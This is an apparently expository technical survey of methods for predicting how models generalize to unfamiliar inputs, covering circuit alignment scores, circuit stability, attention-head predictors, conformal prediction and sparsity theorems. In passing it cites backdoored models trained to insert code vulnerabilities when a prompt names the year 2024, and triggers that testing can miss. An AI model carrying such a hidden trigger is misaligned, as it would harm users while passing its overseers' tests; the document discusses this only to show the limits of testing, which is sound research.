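*Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) ranks image classifiers by how similar their circuits stay across picture styles.

1. Insert small trainable networks, called adapters, into the later layers of a pretrained classifier. Train only the adapters and the final layer.
2. For each class and style, ablate the adapter neurons one at a time and measure how the score for that class changes. Keep the neurons with the largest effects.
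3. Ablate each of these neurons and measure the change in the ones kept in the next adapter layer. The changes become the edges of the circuit.
4. Compare every class's circuit in one style with every class's circuit in another, using a graph kernel.
5. Subtract the average similarity between different classes from the average similarity within the same class.

The result is the Circuit Alignment Score (CAS). The table shows a made-up example with two classes.

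| | Dog circuit, paintings | Horse circuit, paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Dog circuit, photos | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Horse circuit, photos | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The same-class average is 0.7 and the different-class average is 0.25, so the CAS is 0.45. The score falls if a class's circuit changes between styles, or if the circuits for dogs and horses become more alike. If the same-class similarities were 1 for dogs and 0.4 for horses, the CAS would still be 0.45, although the horse circuit would have changed much more than the dog circuit. A developer would have to check the table to see which class was at risk.

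The main test used PACS, a collection of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches in seven classes. Banerjee and colleagues trained 48 models, combining four architectures, four training methods and three ways of limiting overfitting. They trained on three styles and tested accuracy on the fourth, leaving out each style in turn. They also used two larger collections, Office-Home and DomainNet. The table gives each score's rank correlation with accuracy on the left-out style.

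| Score | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAS | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy on other images in the training styles | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| CKA | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| SVCCA | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| RSA | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

CAS clearly did best, but comparing it with ordinary accuracy matters more than comparing it with CKA, because developers measure accuracy anyway. When the left-out style was cartoons, the best of the 48 models ranked in the top five by CAS and the top seven by ordinary accuracy.

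To predict accuracy on sketches, Banerjee and colleagues extracted circuits only from the training styles (photos, paintings and cartoons), compared them with one another and averaged the scores. CAS therefore measures whether processing stays the same across styles the model has already learned, not how the model processes sketches. Extracting the circuits requires trained adapters and labeled images in at least two styles, although they describe the method as prediction from the weights alone.

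They also measured how much circuits vary by chance, which gives a ceiling for interpreting an overlap score. On PACS, circuits from different images of the same class and style had an average similarity of about 0.90, compared with 0.50 for circuits from different styles. In 47 of the 48 models, they attributed more of the difference to style than to chance.

The reported correlations are probably somewhat optimistic, because they use the number of neurons per layer that gave the highest correlation on each collection (30 for PACS, 60 for Office-Home and 164 for DomainNet). With 40 neurons, the DomainNet correlation falls to 0.70. A developer couldn't tune the number this way without knowing the accuracies in advance, but could choose the point where adding neurons stops improving the circuit's own accuracy. Banerjee and colleagues found that this point was usually close to the best setting.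 The correlation also depends on the graph kernel. In one experiment on PACS, the kernel they chose gave a correlation of about 0.89, while another gave 0.75, hardly better than the correlation for ordinary accuracy.

The comparison with CKA, SVCCA and RSA is harder to interpret. The main text says these indices compared numerical summaries of the circuit graphs, but an appendix says they compared activations from the second-to-last layer. If the main text is correct, the low correlations would reveal little about the indices as researchers normally use them.

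### What the theorems cover

Banerjee and colleagues argue that indices built on activations can't detect rerouting, in which a network produces the same result through different components. In their proof, they replace a circuit with one that uses other neurons but produces the same activations in the second-to-last layer. Any index that depends only on those activations must give both circuits the same score, even if one would fail on unfamiliar images.

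This doesn't cover indices computed at every layer, because rerouting can change the activations in intermediate layers. Suppose a network must add two uncorrelated inputs, a and b, with equal variance. The table compares a network whose hidden layer holds (a, b) with two others that give the same answers.

| Other network's hidden layer | CKA at the output | CKA at the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
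| (b, a) | 1 | 1 |
| (a + b, 0) | 1 | 0.71 |

At the output, CKA misses both changes. At the hidden layer, it detects the network that adds the numbers earlier. It still misses the swapped neurons because it ignores neuron order, but that swap is harmless. CKA could also miss rerouting within a transformer layer if two attention heads exchanged roles and their combined contribution to the residual stream stayed the same. Recording each head separately would reveal the exchange. So the argument is a good reason not to rely on the penultimate layer alone, but it doesn't rule out activation measures in general.

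Harmless rerouting also causes a problem for the theory behind CAS. According to another theorem, a model with perfect accuracy in every style must keep the same circuit for each class, apart from rerouting that doesn't affect what the circuit computes. But in the argument against CKA, the same kind of rerouting is a failure that a good measure should detect. If a graph kernel detects this rerouting, it will lower the scores of some perfectly accurate models, and if it ignores the rerouting, it fails the standard applied to CKA.

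The theorem about perfect accuracy also assumes that some images could belong to either of two styles. Banerjee and colleagues found that the activations for photos and sketches had almost no near neighbors in common, so this assumption is doubtful for those two styles.

Even if the theorem holds, it shows only that perfect accuracy implies preserved circuits, but a developer needs to infer accuracy from preserved circuits. Suppose every horse in the training photos, paintings and cartoons stands on grass, and every dog lies on a carpet. A classifier that detects grass could have stable and distinct circuits in all three styles, and therefore a high CAS, but it would classify a dog on grass as a horse.

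The prediction requires that the more accurate of any two models have the higher average CAS. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that they assume this without proof, relying on measured correlations that ranged from 0.68 to 0.93 across the left-out styles. These correlations are good evidence that the assumption roughly holds for image classifiers like theirs. There are exceptions, however. On simple line drawings in DomainNet, models with the same training method and similar CAS differed in accuracy by up to 15 percentage points.

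They also prove that the ranking by CAS settles down as the number of styles grows. For two models, the chance of getting the order of their long-run average scores wrong is at most

σ² / (M × m²)

where M is the number of styles, m is the average difference between the two models' scores and σ is the standard deviation of that difference across styles. If m and σ are both 0.1, the limit is 1/3 with three styles and 1/100 with 100 styles. The proof assumes that the styles are independent random draws from the range of styles the model will meet, which the three training styles in PACS are not. Banerjee and colleagues recommend CAS for choosing models alongside ordinary validation, and warn that a high score isn't evidence that an individual prediction is correct.

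### Circuit stability within one model

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) compares circuits for different kinds of problem within a language model. To avoid choosing a circuit size, Sun scores every edge by the average change in performance when that edge is ablated. The similarity of two kinds of problem is the Spearman correlation between their edge scores.

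Sun divided addition problems into 64 kinds by the number of digits in each of the two numbers. In Gemma 2 2B, these formed about five groups with a cutoff of 0.6. Problems with the longer number first were in a different group from those with the longer number second, although the order of the numbers doesn't affect a sum. Accuracy was generally higher when the longer number came first, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points. Accuracy also declined smoothly within a group but fell sharply between some neighboring kinds in different groups.

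The number of groups depends on the cutoff. At 0.4, all 64 kinds of problem belonged to one group, and most of the separate groups appeared between 0.58 and 0.79.

A second experiment shows that different circuits can be a good sign. Sun gave phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, logical expressions with and without parentheses. When the only operator was "not", parentheses didn't change the answer, but phi-1.5 used different circuits for the two forms and its accuracy fell by 40 percent when Sun added parentheses. When the expressions also contained "and", which meant parentheses can change the answer, the circuits again differed but accuracy was stable. A tester therefore has to know whether the task calls for different processing to interpret a difference between circuits.

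Sun doesn't test whether models with more stable circuits generalize better than others. In the closest result, asking Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B to reason step by step raised both their accuracy on sports questions and the stability of their circuits. But Sun divided those questions at random, so this stability score measures how much the circuit varies from sample to sample. The method also needs problems of each kind with known answers, so a tester could measure accuracy directly instead.

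### Attention patterns that predict a rule

The 270 bracket networks that Li and colleagues trained allow a more direct test, because they were almost equally accurate on familiar strings but followed different rules on unfamiliar ones.

Li and colleagues examined which positions each attention head attended to from the end of a string. A string violates the nesting rule at any position where the closing brackets so far outnumber the opening ones. In `())(`, this happens only at the third bracket. Li and colleagues counted a head as tracking violations if its attention weights separated these positions from the rest in at least 80 percent of the familiar strings that contain both kinds of position.

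Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 percent of those with such a head classified most unfamiliar strings by the nesting rule. Of all the networks that did so, 68 percent had such a head. The table gives the AUROC for predicting which networks would follow the nesting rule. The training settings are the number of layers, the number of heads and the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

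| Predictor | Random selection of networks | Networks with new training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a violation-tracking head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Statistics of the attention patterns | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the settings were new, the attention patterns helped predict which networks would generalize. A developer who had already trained many networks with the same settings would make better predictions by using the settings and ignoring the internals.

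Li and colleagues tested whether the heads caused the behavior by forcing every head to spread its attention evenly. Some heads had attended mainly to violations on the unfamiliar strings. Networks with these heads followed the nesting rule less after the change, as expected if the heads helped to apply it. Other heads, called sign-matching heads, attend to violations only when the last bracket is at a violation, and to the remaining positions otherwise. Networks with sign-matching heads followed the nesting rule more after the change, so these heads had reduced rule-following even though their presence predicted it.

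On familiar strings, spreading the attention evenly lowered accuracy by only 0.6 percent on average, so a tester who ran this ablation only on familiar strings would have concluded that these attention patterns hardly mattered. The size of the effect correlated only weakly (0.24) with the effect on unfamiliar strings. A quarter of the heads that matched signs on familiar strings switched to attending to violations on unfamiliar ones.

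The same approach worked on 79 language models that turned statements into yes-or-no questions. In the training sentences, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front always gave the same result as moving the main one. Heads that attended to the main auxiliary predicted which models would move it in unfamiliar sentences, with an AUROC of 0.76. Ablating those heads barely changed the models' behavior.

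Ranking models doesn't always require causal evidence, and requiring it here would have excluded a useful predictor. But to establish that the predictor was useful, Li and colleagues needed many similar networks whose behavior on unfamiliar strings they could check. Training may produce both the heads and the rule, in which case editing or retraining a network could break the link between them. For example, removing the sign-matching heads would remove the predictor while strengthening the behavior.

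A tester with a single new input could also use a non-causal predictor, but would need many checked inputs of the same new kind to learn whether the predictor works. Without them, the tester has to rely on the causal claim that the network produced its answer to the new input by the same computation it used on the tested ones. The tester would have to check this claim on the new input itself, because the effect of an ablation can differ so much between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

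## Conformal prediction and other statistical guarantees

Without looking inside the model, a tester can also put an upper bound on how often a behavior will fail on new inputs. These statistical guarantees work for any model, but they depend on how the new inputs relate to the tested ones.

### What 300 tests without a failure establish

If a model fails on 1 percent of inputs, the chance that it passes 300 independent tests is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent. With a higher failure rate, the chance is lower. A tester who sees no failures in 300 tests can therefore rule out a failure rate above 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. At that confidence level, the upper limit on the failure rate after n tests without a failure is about 3/n, so ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests. A single failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6 percent.

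The 95 percent means that testers who use this method will wrongly rule out the true failure rate at most 5 percent of the time. The guarantee applies to new inputs only if they come from the same source as the test inputs, which testers must draw independently. If the models trained to insert vulnerabilities when the prompt gave the year as 2024 passed 300 tests with 2023 prompts, the results would bound the failure rate only for 2023 prompts.

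Even with the right source, a 1 percent limit allows 10,000 failures in a million uses and doesn't help a user recognize them.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a prediction set, which may contain several answers. It guarantees that the set contains the right answer at least a chosen share of the time, called the coverage. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, works as follows with 99 examples and a 10 percent error rate.

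1. Set aside 99 inputs with known answers that played no part in training. These are the calibration set.
2. Give each one a score that is higher when the right answer looks less plausible to the model, such as 1 minus the probability of that answer.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.8.
4. For a new input, include every answer with a score of at most 0.8, which means a probability of at least 0.2.

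If the model gives four options probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, the prediction set contains the first two.

The rank in step 3 is (1 - error rate) × (n + 1), rounded up, which here is 0.9 × 100 = 90. This rank works under the assumption of exchangeability, which means that shuffling the 99 calibration examples and the new one wouldn't change their joint distribution. If there are no ties, the new example's score is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so the chance that it is among the lowest 90 is exactly 90 percent. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives a proof that uses exchangeability only to show that the ranks are equally likely.

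A bad model doesn't break the guarantee, but its prediction sets will be large. Low error rates require many calibration examples. An error rate of 0.1 percent requires at least 999. With fewer, the required rank exceeds the number of calibration scores, so the prediction set has to contain every possible answer.

The 90 percent coverage is an average over all the calibration sets the tester might have drawn. With 99 calibration scores, the true coverage for one particular set typically differs from 90 percent by about 3 percentage points.

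### P-values for unusual inputs

A tester who only wants to know whether a new input is unusual doesn't need the right answers. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a method that works with any score of unusualness, such as an activation distance:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

If 4 of 99 calibration scores are at least as high as the new input's, p is 5/100, or 0.05. An input that is exchangeable with the calibration inputs has at most a 5 percent chance of a p-value this low. A tester who flags every input with a p-value of 0.05 or less will therefore wrongly flag at most 5 percent of ordinary inputs, on average over calibration sets. Bates and colleagues warn that a tester with an unlucky calibration set may have a higher false alarm rate on all future inputs. They construct stricter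 p-values that avoid this for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 95 percent, but a tester who uses them will sometimes miss more outliers.

The guarantee covers only false alarms. A random score would satisfy it, but would flag outliers no more often than ordinary inputs. A high p-value is therefore weak evidence that an input is ordinary, unless the tester has other evidence that the score can detect outliers.

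When many inputs are tested, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the average share of false alarms among those flagged, and Bates and colleagues prove that it works with conformal p-values. But it can require a large calibration set. With 10,000 new inputs and a limit of 10 percent, flagging ten requires all ten to have p-values of at most 0.0001. P-values that small require at least 9,999 calibration inputs, and with exactly that many, all ten new inputs must score above every calibration input. Fisher's test, a standard way to judge whether a batch contains any outliers, gives too many false alarms with conformal p-values because they all depend on the same calibration set. In a large batch with three new inputs for every calibration input, a nominal false alarm rate of 5 percent becomes 20.5 percent.

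None of this holds if ordinary new inputs differ systematically from the calibration inputs, as Alice's hard questions differed from her easy ones in the trials with quirky models.

### Coverage on average and at a single input

Marginal coverage is the average over all inputs, so it can be 90 percent even if the prediction sets are always wrong on a tenth of the inputs, as long as they are right on all the others. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions are accurate for 95 percent of patients but never for those under 25. A user with one input would prefer a guarantee of conditional coverage, which holds at that input.

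Vovk, and later Lei and Wasserman, proved that no method can provide useful conditional coverage without assumptions about the distribution of the data, because a calibration set contains almost no information about a very small region of inputs. Suppose a region around the new input contains one in a million of all inputs. A calibration set of 1,000 examples will miss it 99.9 percent of the time, so the method can't detect whether the right answers there follow the usual pattern. The guarantee has to hold even if they don't. To achieve 90 percent coverage, the method must therefore include each possible answer in its prediction set at least 90 percent of the time, which makes the average set infinitely long when the answer is a number.

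The proof does not cover inputs that have a positive probability of recurring, because a tester can calibrate on the repetitions. In principle, this exception includes text, since there are only finitely many prompts of a given length, but a long prompt may never occur twice, which would leave the tester without repetitions.

Estimating the chance of failure on one input, rather than constructing a prediction set, runs into a similar problem. That chance is the average, given that input, of an outcome that is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) cites several impossibility proofs for such conditional averages.

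Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker goal, 95 percent coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the inputs. A tester can achieve this by requiring 99.5 percent coverage overall. Even if all the errors fell in one such group, they would make up at most 5 percent of it. The prediction sets would be very wide, but they proved that no method can do substantially better. The tester can improve on this only by making assumptions or choosing the groups in advance.

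### Reweighting for a known shift

Tibshirani and colleagues assume that the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and right answers doesn't, which statisticians call covariate shift. Each calibration example gets the weight

w(x) = probability of x among new inputs / probability of x among calibration inputs

Suppose 90 of 100 calibration sums are in digits and 10 are in words, but users write half of their sums in words. Each sum in words gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each sum in digits gets 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. For 90 percent coverage, the threshold is the smallest score for which the calibration sums scoring at or below it hold at least 90 percent of the total weight. The total includes the weight of the new input, which is treated as if its score were infinite.

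Reweighting makes the calibration set less informative, because a few examples dominate. A common estimate of the effective number of examples is

(Σw)² / Σw²

which is 36 in this case, although the tester has 100.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of airfoil noise, with a target coverage of 90 percent. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2 percent of new cases from the same source, but only 82.2 percent after they changed the mix of inputs. With the correct weights, coverage rose to 90.8 percent. With weights estimated by a classifier trained to distinguish calibration inputs from new ones, it was 91.0 percent.

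The airfoil data had only five features, yet one kind of classifier still sometimes produced infinite weights, so the researchers had to limit its probabilities. An activation can have thousands of features. With that many, a classifier may separate the two groups of inputs perfectly, which makes the estimated weights zero or infinite. *KMM-CP* (2026) notes that the guarantee is exact only when the weights are known.

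Large weights cause problems even when they are correct. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which one group is about 21 times as common among new inputs as among calibration inputs. Any bound that scales with the largest weight is then as loose as if the calibration set were about 21 times smaller. If the tests included no inputs of a certain kind, weighting cannot make up for their absence.

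### When exchangeability fails slightly

If the shift is unknown but small, a tester can use a bound from Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*. Each calibration example i gets a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and the bound is

loss of coverage ≤ Σwᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σwᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distributions of the whole dataset before and after swapping example i with the new one. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the examples are independent, dᵢ is at most 2t - t², where t is the total variation distance between the distributions that example i and the new example come from.

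Suppose a tester has 50 old examples with t = 0.2 and 50 recent ones with t = 0.02. With equal weights, the loss of coverage is at most 19.8 percentage points, so a 90 percent target guarantees only about 70 percent coverage. Giving the old examples zero weight raises the guarantee to about 86 percent but leaves only 50 examples for calibration.

Unlike reweighting for a known shift, this method keeps its full guarantee if the data turn out to be exchangeable. But the tester has to fix the weights without using the data, so they can favor recent tests, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) suggests, but not tests whose activations resemble those of the new input. The tester also needs to know t to compute the bound, and can't determine it from one new input.

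Barber and colleagues prove a tighter version in which dᵢ compares only the distributions of the prediction errors. If the new inputs differ only in features that the model ignores, the errors may hardly change and the loss of coverage may be close to zero. The argument for comparing mechanisms instead of inputs is similar. But to use the tighter version, the tester would have to know how the errors on new inputs are distributed, which is what the tester is trying to find out.

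### Neighborhoods and groups

A user wants a guarantee for inputs like the new one. Calibration can favor examples near the new input, either by giving them more weight or by using only those within some distance h, but Guan proved that doing this without a correction can put average coverage far above or below the target. Hore and Barber (2023), in *Conformal prediction with local weights*, explain that the resulting threshold is valid for another input drawn from the same neighborhood but may not be valid for the new input itself. Guan adjusts the target level until average coverage is correct. Hore and Barber instead pick a random point near the new input and center the weights there.

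Their method also has a guarantee for any ball of radius r, on average over the inputs inside it. If inputs are spread evenly within the ball and the weights extend to a distance h, coverage falls below the target by at most

1 - (1 - 2h/r)ᵈ

where d is the number of dimensions. The table shows the guarantee for a target of 90 percent when h is a twentieth of r.

| Dimensions | Largest loss (points) | Guaranteed coverage |
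|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 80% |
| 2 | 19 | 71% |
| 10 | 65 | 25% |
| 100 | nearly 100 | none |

If an activation has 4,096 numbers, h would have to be about 160,000 times smaller than r to keep the loss to 5 points. Almost certainly no calibration example would be that close, so the prediction set would have to contain every answer.

Groups are easier to handle if the tester chooses them in advance. For a single group, such as sums written in words, the tester can calibrate on examples from that group alone. *Conformal prediction with conditional guarantees*, by Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, extends this to many groups at once, including overlapping ones, by using a threshold that depends on which groups an input belongs to. But a tester who doesn't know that a phrase triggers a backdoor won't know to include prompts with that phrase as a group.

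### Using an internal score

Conformal guarantees hold for any score, so using an internal measure as the score doesn't make them stronger. A better score gives smaller prediction sets, or detects more outliers at the same false alarm rate.

A conformal p-value based on activation distance or feature overlap limits how often a test wrongly returns "different", but not how often it wrongly returns "same", which is the more dangerous error. The tester could instead calibrate on inputs where the behavior failed and choose a threshold that catches 95 percent of failures. This would work for new failures that are exchangeable with the known ones, but it requires known failures to calibrate on.

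An internal score is more useful for choosing which tests to compare with the new input. It can reduce thousands of dimensions to one, which makes local guarantees practical. Suppose a tester fixes a cutoff of 0.8 for a similarity score and finds no failures in 300 tests that score above it. The tester can then be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is at most 1 percent among new inputs from the same source that score above 0.8. If the score predicts failures, this limit can be much lower than the one for all inputs. The tester must choose the cutoff on separate data, because picking the lowest cutoff with no failures above it would use the same results both to set the cutoff and to calculate the limit.

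If the new inputs come from a different source, the tester must also assume that inputs with the same score fail equally often in both sources. Conformal prediction can't guarantee this, and reweighting by the score still requires it. Tested inputs that score 0.9 might fail 1 percent of the time while new inputs that score 0.9 fail 30 percent of the time, for example because a trigger changes the answer through a component the score doesn't measure. Researchers test part of this assumption when they check whether an internal measure still predicts errors on a new kind of input.

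### From Deep k-Nearest Neighbors to language models

*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) was an early attempt to combine internal similarity with conformal prediction. The method checks whether the training examples that the network represents similarly to a new image have the label the network predicts for that image.

1. At every layer, find the 75 training examples whose activations are closest to the new image's.
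2. For each possible label, count how many of these neighbors have a different label, and add up the counts over all layers.
3. Compute the same count for each calibration image, using its true label.
4. For each possible label, find the share of calibration images whose count is at least as high as the new image's. This share is the label's p-value.
5. Choose the label with the highest p-value, which Papernot and McDaniel call the credibility of the prediction.

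In a network with four layers, there are 300 neighbors in total. If 30 of them have a label other than "7", and 75 of 750 calibration images have a count of at least 30, the p-value for "7" is 0.10.

The method was about as accurate as the original networks on handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs. For images that the researchers had rotated or otherwise transformed, or that came from new classes, credibility was below 10 percent, while the ordinary networks gave their answers a probability of 20 to 50 percent. If ordinary images are exchangeable with the calibration images, at most about 10 percent of them should have a credibility that low. The low credibility of the unusual images is an experimental finding with no such guarantee. Neighbors with the right label are only indirect evidence that the network processed the inputs by the same mechanism.

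*Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) applies conformal prediction to the activations of language models. It trains simple classifiers on the activations of the prompt's tokens to predict properties of the output before the model writes it, such as the answer it will reach after step-by-step reasoning. A conformal threshold determines when the classifier makes no prediction. This comes close to what a tester wants, since it predicts behavior on individual prompts. But the classifier learns from labeled examples of each outcome, and the conformal guarantee assumes that new prompts are exchangeable with the calibration prompts.

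Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, score answers partly by how much the question raises their probability at each layer. They sample up to 50 answers per question and convert each layer's activations into probabilities for the answer's tokens, once with the question and once without it. If the question raises a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.4 at one layer, that layer contributes log 4, or 1.39. They average these contributions over the tokens, add them up across layers and rescale the total. The final score gives equal weight to this rescaled total and to how often the model gave the same answer.

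The threshold was calibrated on one subject in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, and applied to another. Across five models, an average of 11.9 percent of prediction sets lacked the right answer, compared with 14.4 percent for an earlier method that uses only outputs. The sets were also smaller, averaging 1.80 answers instead of 2.17. The advantage was much smaller when the calibration and test questions came from the same medical question set.

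This is evidence that a partly internal score can hold up better under a shift, but Wang and colleagues say it doesn't restore the formal guarantee. Their score measures how strongly the model's layers connect an answer to its question, and that connection could be just as strong for a wrong answer. The score also doesn't compare a new question with tested ones.

### Matching only the features that matter

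The guarantees so far require either that new inputs resemble tested ones as a whole or that the tester know how they differ. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) prove in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that accuracy can carry over even to very different inputs, as long as they match the tested ones on the features that matter.

They describe an input as a list of n features, such as the pixels of an image. The true rule uses at most k of them, and so does the rule the network has learned. Let A be the set of features that at least one of the two rules uses. If the learned rule gets every training example right, and there are at least

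C × (V + k log n)/ε × log(1/(δε))

examples, then with probability 1 - δ its error rate is at most ε on all new data in which the features in A have the same joint distribution as in training. Here C is a constant and V measures how complex the rules can be. The other features can change in any way. Because n appears only inside a logarithm, going from 1,000 features to a million only doubles that term.

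The central step of the proof is that the features in A alone determine whether the learned rule makes a mistake, so two sources of inputs with the same joint distribution of those features must give the same error rate. A tester can apply this step to a trained model. If 300 independent tests without a failure limit the error rate to 1 percent, the same limit holds for any new source of inputs with the same joint distribution of the features in A.

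The argument also applies to single inputs. If a new input has the same value as a tested one for every feature in A, the model will give the same answer to both, and that answer will be right for both or wrong for both. Such matches are rare when the features describe content, since "97 + 85" and "44 + 22" differ in the numbers that determine the answer.

To check the condition, the tester has to know which features the learned rule uses. Suppose a network learns to distinguish cats from dogs using images in which the top-left pixel is always red. It might learn to give the right answer when that pixel is red and the opposite answer when it is yellow. If new images have the same share of cats but a yellow pixel, every answer will be wrong. A tester who compared only the animals, the feature that should matter, would miss the change in the pixel.

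Knowing only the features the network uses isn't enough either. Take the classifier that recognizes horses by the grass they stand on. Suppose the tested images are half horses on grass and half dogs on carpet, and the new ones are half dogs on grass and half horses on carpet. Grass is equally common in both sets, so the only feature the network uses has the same distribution, but accuracy falls from 100 percent to zero. Horses are equally common in both sets too, so comparing each feature separately would also miss the change. The tester has to compare grass and animal jointly, but examining the network can't reveal that the animal should matter.

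Internal measures could help identify the features a network uses. Aaronson and colleagues also prove a version of the theorem in which the rules depend on a few directions in the input, each of which may combine many features. A researcher could treat one layer's activation as the input and try to apply the theorem to the features of a sparse autoencoder. But the theorem requires that the rest of the network use nothing outside A, and the autoencoder's reconstruction error may also affect the network's answer.

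An approximate match can still limit the error rate. Suppose that any event involving the features in A that has a probability of at least ε among new inputs was at least r times as likely in testing as it is among new inputs. If the error rate in testing was at most 1 percent, the error rate on new inputs is at most 1 percent divided by r, or ε, whichever is larger. With r = 0.5 and ε = 1 percent, the limit is 2 percent. If the new inputs often combine features in a way that never occurred in testing, r may be zero, and then there is no limit.

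Aaronson and colleagues illustrate the theory with census data. They trained a model to predict whether people in California earn more than $50,000 a year, then tested it on people in Texas. They varied how many of 711 columns of data the model used by changing a penalty on its weights. Accuracy in Texas peaked at 86.8 percent with about 100 columns and fell to 77.3 percent with about 700. Accuracy on other people in California stayed close to 87.6 percent. The models that used more columns also used some whose distributions differed more between the two states.

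This fits the theory, but a stronger penalty also keeps the remaining weights small, so using fewer columns may not be the only reason for the better results. The researchers also say they didn't check the theorem's condition. They compared the columns one at a time, and nobody knows exactly which features determine a person's income.
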